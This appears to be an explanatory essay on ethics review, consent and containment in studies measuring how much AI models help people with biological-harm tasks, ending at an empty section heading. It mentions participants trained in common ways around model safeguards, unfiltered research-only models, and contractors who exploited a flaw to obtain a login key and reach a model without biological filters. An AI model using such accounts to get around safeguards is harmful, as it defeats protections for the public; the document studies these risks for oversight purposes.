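# Ethics review and participant protection in studies of AI misuse uplift

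## What participants do in misuse uplift studies and who reviews them

A misuse uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on tasks relevant to causing serious harm, compared with people who lack that access. AI companies and governments use the results to help judge whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. "Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that RAND, a US research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to what bad actors could do. "Misuse" distinguishes studies of harmful tasks from studies of, say, programming or legal work.

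The participants are volunteers, or sometimes the organisers' own staff, who stand in for an attacker. Most of the ethical problems come from this role, because a task close to a real hazard may teach a participant something dangerous, while one far enough away to be safe yields weak evidence about attackers.

### From recruitment to scoring

Participants go through a series of steps similar to those in a drug trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), that the company ran with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The organisers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. All were US citizens or permanent residents and had passed a criminal background check. They gave informed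 consent, signed a non-disclosure agreement and received training in confidentiality, the risk of research being misused and how to get good answers from an LLM.

Researchers then randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, as a control, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Because the assignment was random, the two halves should not differ in any other way that matters, so researchers can attribute a gap in scores to the model. Each participant wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the median participant took about three.

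A Gryphon virologist scored the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Uplift was the average score with AI minus the average score without it. On a ten-point accuracy scale, uplift was 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither figure was statistically significant.

A study should end with a debriefing, spoken or written, in which researchers explain the study, check on the participant and restate continuing duties such as keeping the tasks confidential. Researchers are then left with sensitive material that could help someone cause harm: participants' plans, chat logs, notes, scoring guides and detailed results. OpenAI withheld its task list and rubric for that reason.

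### What the tasks expose people to

In written attack-planning studies, such as the OpenAI experiment, participants read hazardous information and assemble it in their own words, but they don't handle microbes. The control group is also exposed, since its members spend hours searching for the material, and OpenAI's staff found more dangerous content online than they had expected. That finding could be reassuring, because participants could have found the information anyway, or worrying, because it shows how much people can find in an afternoon of directed searching.

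Studies that use computer-based biology problems are more like an examination. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, including questions about laboratory troubleshooting and longer programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through many problems over two months, alternately with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming, mostly did one task each under one condition. Participants in such a study practise solving the kind of problem that would stop a beginner, rather than writing an attack plan, and they work for much longer than in a planning exercise. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's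 headline says they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

In hands-on laboratory studies, participants can also gain practical skills and face physical danger. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 people, four-fifths of them undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid, through growing cells and assembling DNA, to producing a common laboratory virus and quantifying RNA. Participants received goals, equipment and safety training, but no instruction in the techniques. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. But over half of each group succeeded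 at growing cells, which matters more ethically because it means the study left many people with a skill they had lacked, whether or not they had AI.

All three examples come from biology because the most detailed public accounts are of biology studies. Researchers also run misuse uplift studies in cybersecurity, where volunteers attack a practice network.

### Who can be harmed

The most familiar risks in these studies are those to participants. Thinking about mass harm for hours may distress them. Researchers also monitor them closely. OpenAI logged searches and model queries, and for the expert group it confiscated phones and had a proctor watch the screens. Participants may worry, with some reason, about how an employer or the police would view a record of their searches. Those working in a laboratory can have accidents. Researchers have measured little of this. Hong and colleagues tracked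 frustration and effort, but they used a standard workload questionnaire, which would not detect distress at the subject matter.

Staff face the same laboratory dangers as participants, and some learn more than any participant does, because task writers know the correct answers and scorers read everyone's attempts. This knowledge also gives anyone who wants the material a reason to approach them.

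Third-party risk is the danger that a study creates for people who are not in it and have not consented. A participant could use what they learned to cause harm, somebody could leak or steal the outputs, or a laboratory accident could spread beyond the building. The chance in any one study is presumably small, though nobody has a good estimate, and the possible harm is very large. OpenAI limited its sample because of this risk. It reasoned that each repetition exposes a new group to hazardous information and that other developers' studies add to the total. However, having fewer participants weakens a study's statistics.

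### Review boards

A review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. US regulations call it an institutional review board (IRB), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees much of the system. HHS's question-and-answer page *45 CFR 46* traces the system's history from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, written to judge Nazi experiments on prisoners, to a series of American research scandals that led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The act created a commission whose 1979 Belmont Report is still the ethical basis of US review.

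The Belmont Report, which HHS reproduces on its *Read the Belmont Report* page, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, which requires voluntary and informed consent, and protecting those who cannot. It allows obstructing people's choices only when these are "clearly detrimental to others". Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximising possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

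A review board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone unconnected with the institution. It checks that the researchers have kept risks to participants low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that recruitment is fair, that the consent form is honest and easy to understand, and that private data will stay private. Boards give little consideration to people outside the study, and under one clause in the rules they are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Separate biosafety committees review the physical safety of biological laboratory work.

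How much scrutiny a study gets depends on its risk. The dividing line is minimal risk, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. US review has three levels:

- **Exempt** research falls into one of a few low-risk categories and escapes most of the requirements. The website PolicyRisk counts eight, among them "benign behavioral interventions", meaning brief and harmless activities such as solving puzzles. RAND's board, for example, exempted a set of interviews with people who run uplift studies.
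- **Expedited** review is for research of no more than minimal risk that fits a published list of procedures. One or more experienced members can approve it without a meeting.
- **Full** review goes to a meeting of the board, where a majority of those present must approve.

eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*, current to June 2026, still has separate sections for exempt and expedited research. Where an uplift study belongs is arguable. Eight weeks in a laboratory is hard to call brief. An afternoon of written planning could plausibly pass as minimal risk, provided that the board looks only at the person doing the writing.

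Organisations without their own review board can pay a commercial board to review their protocols. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from one such board, Advarra. They also convened an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Participants in OpenAI's study gave consent through Gryphon Scientific's own IRB process. Zhang and colleagues name no board in their main text, though one may have reviewed their study.

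US law does not always require ethics review of uplift studies. The federal Common Rule, which 15 departments and agencies have adopted, covers research that they conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so it usually doesn't apply when a private company pays for its own uplift study. Drug and device trials need review regardless of who pays, but uplift studies don't test drugs or devices. According to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, regulators considered extending the rule to clinical trials without federal money but dropped the idea. The change would probably have missed uplift studies anyway, because the rule defines a clinical trial by its health-related outcomes. State law can go further, and Maryland applies the federal standards to research regardless of funding.

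The definition of research leaves further room to avoid review. The Code of Federal Regulations counts an activity as research only if it is designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a company might say that testing one unreleased model for an internal decision does not qualify. That argument looks weak once the company publishes the results as a contribution to science. For government bodies, Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists certain authorised national-security operations among the activities that do not count as research. Many private organisations still seek review because journals, university partners and insurers tend to ask for it.

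The United Kingdom has no single counterpart to the Common Rule. National Health Service (NHS) research ethics committees review studies involving NHS patients and some other types of study specified by law, such as trials of medicines. Universities run their own committees for most other research, largely because funders and journals expect it. Much as in the United States, a private company testing healthy adult volunteers on a computer would usually seek review only by choice or because a contract required it.

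### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified information hazards in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads to someone who could do harm with it. One type is the attention hazard, which comes from pointing people towards information that is already available. Zhang and colleagues classify their own paper as an attention hazard because it publicises that AI can make up for missing expertise. They published aggregate results anyway, arguing that hiding the finding would slow the people trying to build safeguards, but they left out operational detail. An uplift study can therefore create information hazards through what both its participants and its readers learn.

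Dual-use research is legitimate research whose knowledge, methods or products someone could use to cause harm. Much of microbiology qualifies to some degree, because understanding how a pathogen spreads helps both vaccine designers and attackers. Dual-use reviewers assess that potential and consider how researchers should run, store or publish the work. Dual-use review and human-subjects review protect different people, and a project can need one without the other. A study of bacteria in a flask, for example, has no human participants but may still need dual-use review. OpenAI taught its participants about the seven types of experimental effect that US dual-use policy then covered, in effect asking volunteers to share a responsibility that normally rests with scientists.

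### How much is public

Outsiders can check very little of what participants do in misuse uplift studies or who reviews them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and all but one were randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Seven examined, at least in part, whether AI could enable worst-case misuse. Nine of the 16 had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The paper does not report how many of those three were among the seven on misuse.

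Even these counts probably overstate the field's openness. The interviewers approached 53 experts, and only one person from an AI company took part. One interviewee complained that the documents companies publish with their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or completed a long planning task. When such basic details are missing, readers will rarely learn how the organisers screened participants or what the consent form disclosed.

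### Three views of protection

Some people hold that ordinary human-subjects review is enough if the volunteers are informed and the board is competent. Others want to control the hazard itself by vetting participants, securing the work environment, and splitting tasks so that the answers do not combine into one usable plan. A third group thinks participants should never handle the hazard and should instead work on harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. The disagreement is over whether screening can keep a dangerous participant out, how much hazardous knowledge people retain afterwards, what researchers owe participants before, during and after a study, and who decides what happens to the sensitive outputs.

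## The view that ordinary human-subjects review is enough

On the view that ordinary review is enough, a board needs to consider only how a study might affect its volunteers, and criminal law deals with anything the volunteers might later do to others. This view is more common in practice than in print. Researchers who run lightly protected studies don't argue for it, so the best case for it has to come from the text of the US rules and from older disputes about what review boards are for.

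### Consenting adults and public material

An adult can legally spend a week in a library reading about epidemics and past terrorist attacks without a committee's approval. Volunteers in a written uplift study do something similar, after hearing what the tasks involve. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal describes two ethical views as obstacles to sound research ethics. He argues that neo-Kantian anti-paternalism, roughly the idea that it is disrespectful to override competent adults' choices for their own good, tends to permit harm to which people consent. He also argues that agent-relative ethics, in which people answer chiefly for their own acts, puts little emphasis on preventing violations by others. A defender of ordinary review could accept both views. Consent would then settle the risk to the participant, and a participant who went on to commit a crime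 would be the one to blame for it.

Much of the hazardous material is also public. OpenAI's staff found more of it online than they had expected. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three plan biological attacks on paper for a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and reviewed the teams' conversations with two LLMs. They concluded that even the most troubling answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. If so, a would-be attacker gains little by enrolling in a study and could learn the same things at home with nobody watching.

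This is less reassuring given the result of one team in the RAND study, whose members knew LLMs well but had no background in biology or operations. They earned the highest score of all 15 teams, apparently by reading published academic papers closely. The ranking is uncertain because only four experts scored their plan instead of eight, and it never went through the adjudication process, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The team led the runner-up by only 0.13 points on a nine-point scale, but it beat every other team with the same scenario by more than 1.5 points. Public facts can still be scattered, and a study gives people a goal, a deadline and a reason to put them together.

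Bioterrorists are very rare, which also supports the case for ordinary review. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database that lists 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero. (They give the share as 0.0001 per cent, but it is nearer 0.02 per cent.) The chance that one of a hundred volunteers is a future bioterrorist must be tiny. But such attacks have presumably been rare partly because they are hard, so the historical rate is a less reliable guide to what people might do after practising the hard parts.

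A study also involves far fewer people than the release of a model. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson (2020), in *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others*, concludes that research is typically permissible even when it may set back the interests of people outside it. He points, among other things, to a possible bias against planned experiments compared with programmes that an organisation rolls out and studies afterwards. Uplift studies seem to face this bias. A company can give a model to millions of people without asking a review board, yet testing it on 100 volunteers first raises ethical objections. The comparison fails if the company then withholds the model, or releases it with stronger safeguards than the volunteers faced. Robertson is also writing about disadvantage to others, which is much less serious than mass casualties.

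Ordinary review boards also have real power over studies. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board can demand changes, refuse approval, or send someone to observe the consent process and the research. It can invite outside specialists to advise, but they cannot vote. A board reviewing an attack-planning study could therefore consult a biosecurity expert, though it might not think to if it considers the danger outside its responsibility.

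### Minimal risk and the exemption for benign interventions

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, by interacting with them, intervening in their surroundings or using identifiable private data. This definition excludes people who might die in an attack, however foreseeable the danger. A company could argue that even its participants are not subjects, because it wants information about the model, not about them. That argument seems weak when researchers randomly assign people to conditions and score their work.

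A study counts as minimal risk only if the "probability and magnitude" of harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. An afternoon of written planning probably poses minimal risk to the participant, since it resembles a long exam on a grim subject. A review board might worry more about 80 hours of planning mass murder, or about a search history that would look incriminating to an employer. Weeks of laboratory work involve physical dangers that few people face in daily life.

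The definition of minimal risk leaves open whose harm counts, so a board could in principle include harm to outsiders. But the comparison with daily life and routine examinations only really makes sense for participants, and the criteria for approval refer to "risks to subjects". On the natural reading, a study with a remote chance of contributing to mass casualties can still count as minimal risk. If its procedures are also on the published list, it qualifies for expedited review.

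The exemption for benign behavioural interventions could free a study from most of the requirements. It covers research with adults who agree in advance to take part and whose responses the researchers collect orally, in writing or by recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact on the subjects, and the investigator must have no reason to think they will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and deciding how to split a small sum of cash with someone else.

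A single session of hazardous planning easily meets several of these conditions. Whether it is "brief" is harder to judge, since the rule gives no number of hours. The five-hour limit in OpenAI's study might pass, the 13 hours that Zhang and colleagues allowed for their longest task is doubtful, and RAND's seven weeks surely fails. The drafters wrote "on the subjects" after "lasting impact" but put no such limit on "harmless", so a board could read it as harmless to anyone, though they probably meant harmless to the subject. Even on that reading, planning an attack seems out of place in a list with online games and puzzles solved under noise, and an investigator has some reason to expect that a few volunteers will find it offensive.

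The exemption also has a condition about data, which researchers can satisfy in any of three ways:

- They record the responses so that nobody can readily identify the subjects.
- Disclosure of the responses would not reasonably expose subjects to criminal or civil liability, or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- They keep identifiable records, and a board conducts a limited review of the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

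A participant could lose their job over an attack plan with their name on it, so the organisers would need to remove the names or go through limited review. In a limited review, the board would check how well the researchers protected the plans, for the participants' sake, but would not have to ask whether anyone should be writing them. Good confidentiality would also protect the public, although that is not the purpose of the review.

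Studies built on exam questions may not fit the exemption for research that only includes interactions such as educational tests, surveys and interviews. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice problems look like educational tests, but the rule treats manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes as an intervention, and giving some people an AI system while denying it to others arguably does that. The exemption for benign interventions fits better. A cautious board would refuse it to most studies of hazardous planning for their length alone, but a less cautious board could grant it for an afternoon's session without obviously misreading the text.

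### How far the long-range effects clause reaches

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal regulations is the strongest textual support for keeping review boards away from third-party risk. To approve a study, a board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to any expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study can reasonably be expected to produce. The board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for reviewing. The only example given is the possible effect of the research on public policy. The clause is presumably meant to stop board members from vetoing a study because they dislike the possible effects of its findings.

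The clause clearly covers some consequences of an uplift study. A terrorist group might decide from a published result that AI is worth trying, or a company might loosen its safeguards because of a reassuring result, with bad effects years later. In both cases someone applies the study's findings, so the board should not consider the possibility.

A participant who misuses what they learned is a different case. On a broad reading, the clause applies because the participant is applying "knowledge gained in the research" and any attack would be distant and speculative. A narrower and more convincing reading takes that phrase to mean the study's findings. The same paragraph uses "knowledge" for what the study contributes to science, and the Common Rule defines research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. What a volunteer learns while doing a task is an effect of the intervention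 on that person, much like a drug's side effect, rather than a finding. The volunteer could also use it the following week, which is not long-range. On this reading, the clause would not exclude harm from a stolen scoring guide either, since that harm would come from poor security and not from applying the study's results.

This argument is of limited use to critics of ordinary review. Even if the clause doesn't forbid a board from considering a participant's misuse, the criteria don't require it to, because they concern risks to subjects. A board "shall" satisfy itself on each of the listed criteria, but it "should" disregard long-range effects, and that second wording reads more like guidance than a prohibition. Two boards could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to discuss bystanders when reviewing the same protocol, and both would be within the rules.

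The Common Rule does include people outside the study in its later reporting requirements. Boards must have written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". An attempted attack by a former participant would presumably qualify, although it might not count as unanticipated if the organisers chose the tasks because attackers would need them. A duty to report afterwards gives little protection against this kind of harm.

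The clause also skews how a board weighs risks and benefits. Under it, a board can count the importance of an uplift study's results as a benefit, such as helping a company decide whether to release a model, but should not count the long-range harm that might come from applying those results as a risk. This hardly matters for research on, say, memory, but it matters for research on how much easier AI makes an attack, because there the benefits and dangers come largely from the same knowledge.

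### Mission creep

People have complained for decades that review boards do too much. According to a University of Illinois News Bureau report on a white paper about the problem, the rules originally applied to medical institutions with federal grants for research on people. Universities then extended them to research without federal money, partly to avoid scandals and lawsuits. Researchers ended up submitting a lot of paperwork to justify routine surveys and interviews. Critics call this mission creep. One of them, C. K. Gunsalus of the University of Illinois, complained that boards spent too much time on "form over substance". The white paper called for data on whether boards work and for more flexible rules for social science.

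Regulators had anticipated some of the problem. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, the 1974 regulations had no exemptions, and by August 1979 officials were proposing to exclude whole categories of research.

Some critics object to more than paperwork. SAFS, a Canadian society for academic freedom, describes the white paper's argument that mission creep diverts resources and so weakens the protection of participants. It also cites the legal scholar Philip Hamburger, who in 2005 examined whether review boards practise a form of censorship and whether that is lawful. None of these critics was writing about uplift studies, but the censorship complaint has some force there. A board that assessed the danger of knowledge would have to decide which facts an adult may read and write down. Its members may know a great deal about consent forms but nothing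 about biological weapons, so they could easily approve a dangerous protocol because it looked like a questionnaire, or block a harmless one because the word "pathogen" was in the title.

Ethics review may not be a heavy burden on AI research in particular. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, asking them to rate from 0 to 4 how much various obstacles had affected their work with human subjects. Ethics compliance averaged 1.0 overall and 1.6 among technical researchers, the group most affected. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. About 71% of the sample worked in universities, which normally have a review board. Interviewees said the absence of formal ethics review at companies and non-profits made it harder to do research with people, especially high-risk research. A policy manager at one non-profit got around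 this by funding student fellowships at universities. Many misuse uplift studies come from companies and non-profits, where a shortage of ordinary review may be a bigger problem than an excess of it.

In her 2004 essay, as the University of Illinois describes it, Gunsalus noted that many activities outside universities posed much greater risks than the research that boards were examining, such as doctors trying out new surgical devices and biotechnology companies running genetic tests. She wanted more regulation where the risk of harm was greatest and less regulation of extremely low-risk work. A privately funded study that teaches laboratory techniques to novices sounds more like her examples than like a routine survey. The mission-creep critique is therefore a reason to keep boards out of trivial research, and perhaps out of judging ideas, but a poor reason to leave hazardous private research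 alone.

### Bystanders who did not consent

Research ethicists use the term "bystanders" for people outside a study whom it puts at risk. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research*, argue that much of existing regulation and ethics oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders. They came to the issue while serving on a panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. According to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the panel decided that such a trial could be justifiable in principle, with adequate measures to protect the volunteers and the bystanders they might infect. The panel found that it was not justifiable at the time, because nobody had shown that it would speed up a vaccine enough to warrant the risk to either group.

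The panel's reasoning weakens the idea that consent is enough, because a volunteer cannot accept the risk of catching Zika on a neighbour's behalf. The panel also asked how much good the trial would do, given the other studies already planned. Reviewers could ask the same about an uplift study. If three companies have already tested similar models on similar tasks, a fourth study exposes more people to the material for a smaller gain in knowledge.

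Defenders of ordinary review can point out that a Zika volunteer might infect someone without meaning to, whereas a participant in an uplift study has to decide to commit a crime. On an agent-relative view, that decision shifts most of the responsibility away from the researchers. A utilitarian would care much less about who made the final choice than about whether the study made the harm more likely. Most people probably hold a view in between. They would blame the attacker, but also want to know why a researcher had taught a stranger the relevant skill without asking any questions.

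An example with invented numbers shows why risk to bystanders can matter so much. Suppose a study has 100 participants, and each person's participation has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. The expected toll is 100 × 0.0000001 × 100,000, or one death, which no board would accept for a written exercise. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected toll falls to a thousandth of a death, and most people would stop worrying. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high. This uncertainty is a reason to have someone review the risk, but also a reason to doubt that a general-purpose review board could do it well.

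Shah and colleagues wanted research funders, rather than ordinary boards, to take the lead in reviewing risks to bystanders, according to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. Funders would look for proposals that posed substantial risk to bystanders who could not protect themselves, and for those with contentious risk and highly uncertain social value. A small group from a national database of ethicists, policy experts, clinicians, patient representatives and scientists would then scrutinise those proposals. So these ethicists agree with the defenders of ordinary review that bystander risk is a poor fit for the usual board, but they conclude that someone else must review it.

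It is hard to say which other body would judge the danger an uplift study poses to the public. When a company pays for a study of its own model, it has a commercial interest in the result and is the wrong body to judge the danger. Biosafety committees examine laboratory work, which a written study does not involve. Dual-use reviewers mostly look at experiments with organisms or toxins, so a planning exercise may never reach them. The claim that boards should stick to protecting participants would be much stronger if another body were ready to protect everyone else.

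### Two studies with light safeguards

A published study may contain little about how its participants were protected, as the paper by Zhang and colleagues shows. Its ethics appendix is a short passage on privacy and confidentiality. The organisers told participants not to put personally identifying information in their notes, and participants agreed not to share the questions outside the study. The paper mentions neither approval by a review board nor background checks on the 57 novices. Participants took notes in Google Docs, and the organisers logged their queries to the models. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers. It says that the work was entirely digital and involved no biological materials, so anyone wanting to misuse the knowledge would still have to act on it in the real world.

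That last point is fair, and many of the tasks seem suited to light review. Most were exam-style questions, and two of the eight sets were already public. Most of the people who did the written tasks were also in-person staff on hourly pay, so the organisers presumably knew more about them than they would about anonymous online volunteers. The 13-hour task is harder to dismiss. In this expert-level virology design problem, people with engineering backgrounds studied a published paper for up to two hours and then worked through six parts. They averaged 0.58 out of 1 without AI and 0.53 with it. Although the source was public, as defenders of ordinary review would stress, beginners earned more than half the marks after a guided day and a half with it. A good written score does not show that someone could succeed in a laboratory, but a board might still have wanted to consider the possibility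 of such a result beforehand.

In its study, RAND required more of participants and disclosed somewhat more protection for them. Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, and gave each team up to seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan for one of four fictional attackers. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Experts in biology and in security rated each plan for feasibility, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the two ratings, so ratings of 5 and 1 gave a score of 2.2, not 3. Among the 12 main teams, those with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference well within chance. None of the 15 plans reached the range the scorers called satisfactory.

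All the work took place on a protected network with data safeguards, and teams reached the LLMs only through a custom chat interface. The organisers used no classified information and did not require security clearances. They explained this choice because others had called for cleared researchers in this kind of testing. Using colleagues as participants partly served as vetting, since both organisations had already hired them and would notice if they behaved strangely. But employees may find it harder than strangers to refuse a disturbing assignment.

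The RAND report thanks several peer reviewers, including a terrorism scholar and a former director of operational testing at the US Department of Defense, and describes rounds of quality assurance and management review. It does not mention a human-subjects review. RAND has a review board, which may have examined the study or decided that staff playing attackers were doing their jobs, not serving as research subjects. RAND funded the study from donations and its own operating income, so federal funding rules would not have required review.

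Neither study reports having had ordinary human-subjects review, so neither is a clean test of the view that such review is enough. Two other studies, OpenAI's and the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, did involve a review board, so this kind of work can clearly get approval. A board may have seen the first two protocols without the papers mentioning it, but readers cannot tell whether a board judged the risk to be low or was never asked.

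## The view that hazardous studies need vetting, secure rooms and split tasks

Supporters of containment think a study can have a competent review board and honest consent forms and still be dangerous, because volunteers cannot accept risks on behalf of strangers. They think researchers should treat hazardous tasks much as a laboratory treats a dangerous microbe. A technician's signature on a form does not make the microbe safe to handle, so the laboratory controls who comes in, what they can take out and how much material is kept in one place.

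The models are also a hazard, because participants may be using a version that the company has decided the public should not have. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block whatever gets through. Researchers often give participants a version without these safeguards to find out how much the model could help an attacker.

This mattered less in 2024, when GPT-4 added little to what people could find online. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a published report on the model's tests and risks) that the model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. In one trial, 12 biologists with doctorates used a version without safeguards to try to write complete laboratory protocols for producing a virus. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible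 18, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier Claude model. None was complete, and even a perfect protocol would have been hard to carry out.

Two months later, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. If a company restricts a model in this way, a signed consent form seems too little reason to give a volunteer a similar one.

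The experiment that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific published in January 2024 has the fullest public protocol for containing these hazards. Its findings about GPT-4 are now out of date, but later studies have disclosed much less about their safeguards.

### Vetting and training the participants

OpenAI presents five measures as precautions against information hazards, but they address different threats. The measures are a restriction to US citizens and permanent residents, criminal background checks, training, non-disclosure agreements and informed consent.

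The nationality rule and the background check are meant to keep out people who enrol to learn how to cause harm or who might later cause it. OpenAI gives no reason for the nationality rule, but a US organisation may find it easier to check the records of people who live in the US. A person with bad intentions and a clean record would pass both checks, so their value depends on whether screening works at all.

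The non-disclosure agreement and confidentiality training are meant to prevent leaks, including leaks by people who mean no harm. Gryphon's trainers told participants that their answers could help an adversary carry out an attack even if every fact in them came from open sources. Participants were not to discuss the evaluation, post anything about it, save what they wrote or use their phones. A separate session covered dual-use research, with examples from drug development, media research and language models, and how to weigh the benefits of research against its potential for misuse. Much of this was probably familiar to the experts, but some of the students may never have had to think about why a published method could be dangerous.

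The training in how to use language models is more awkward, because it covered common ways around model safeguards as well as how to get better answers. There was a good scientific reason for this, since a real attacker would presumably try the same things, but participants could leave the study with that knowledge.

Informed consent protects the participant but does nothing to prevent a leak or an attack, so it seems out of place on a list of precautions against information hazards. OpenAI also describes no checks on the specialists who wrote the tasks and the scoring guide, although they knew the correct answers and most participants didn't. The specialists worked at a biosecurity consultancy, so they may have passed stricter checks long before the study.

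### Splitting the tasks

Gryphon's specialists based each of the five tasks on a different agent and process, so someone who combined all five answers would not have a plan for any particular weapon. This limits what a bad participant can learn and how much damage a leak can do. Unlike a background check, it does not require anyone to judge a stranger's character.

The pieces of a split task can still be hazardous. The one example task that OpenAI published, from the acquisition stage, required participants to describe an entire laboratory procedure, including how to get the equipment and materials. A good answer would greatly help a group that already had the rest of a plan. Splitting therefore protects better against a beginner who needs every stage than against a capable group stuck on one.

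Splitting the work made the answers easier to score, since discrete tasks have right answers and the scorers could see at which stage the model helped. But it prevented the researchers from observing whether GPT-4 helped people connect the stages, for example by steering them away from an early choice that would cause trouble later. If AI is most useful for that kind of planning, a split study will underestimate the danger. Similarly, a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that finding no uplift on one pathway to harm doesn't rule out uplift on the pathways that nobody studied.

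### Securing the model and the room

OpenAI gave students the standard version of GPT-4, which refuses some dangerous requests, and gave experts a research-only version that answered such requests directly. Participants reached the models through an encrypted connection to servers that OpenAI kept behind a firewall, in a restricted part of its systems. The connection worked only during the experiment. OpenAI also used internal controls to minimize access to the research-only version.

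The encryption and the firewall mainly defend against outsiders who want to read the conversations or access the model. The time limit guards against a participant who tries to come back afterwards or someone who steals a participant's login.

The experts worked at a secure site, without their phones and with a proctor watching, which made it difficult to photograph an answer or send it to someone outside. The same rules applied to the control group, who had no access to the model and read public web pages. Taking the control group's phones seems excessive for security alone, but treating the two groups differently could have distorted the comparison. The proctor was also meant to stop the control group from secretly using AI. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed restricted laptops and network-level website blocking for the same purpose. These measures would also make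 hazardous material harder to copy, so some of the same equipment is useful for both security and experimental control.

A secure room cannot stop participants from leaving with what they remember. The only safeguards that help with this are vetting, which affects who takes part, and task splitting, which affects what each participant learns.

Anthropic's work with contractors shows what can happen without controls on access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a risk report the company published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access, often inadequately. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging,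 so nobody could find a worrying conversation without reading the raw transcripts.

In a second incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a login key and used models outside their assigned work. That route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. A connection that expired at the end of each assignment, as OpenAI's did in 2024, might have shortened the exposure.

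Most of these contractors were not in uplift studies, and the episode is ambiguous evidence for containment. Anthropic used another model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A defender of ordinary review could say that 50,000 poorly screened people had access to an unfiltered model for months and apparently nobody did anything terrible with it. But most of the conversations were short and few of the contractors had been asked to plan an attack, whereas participants in an uplift study get hours with the model and a hazardous assignment.

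### What security costs the measurement

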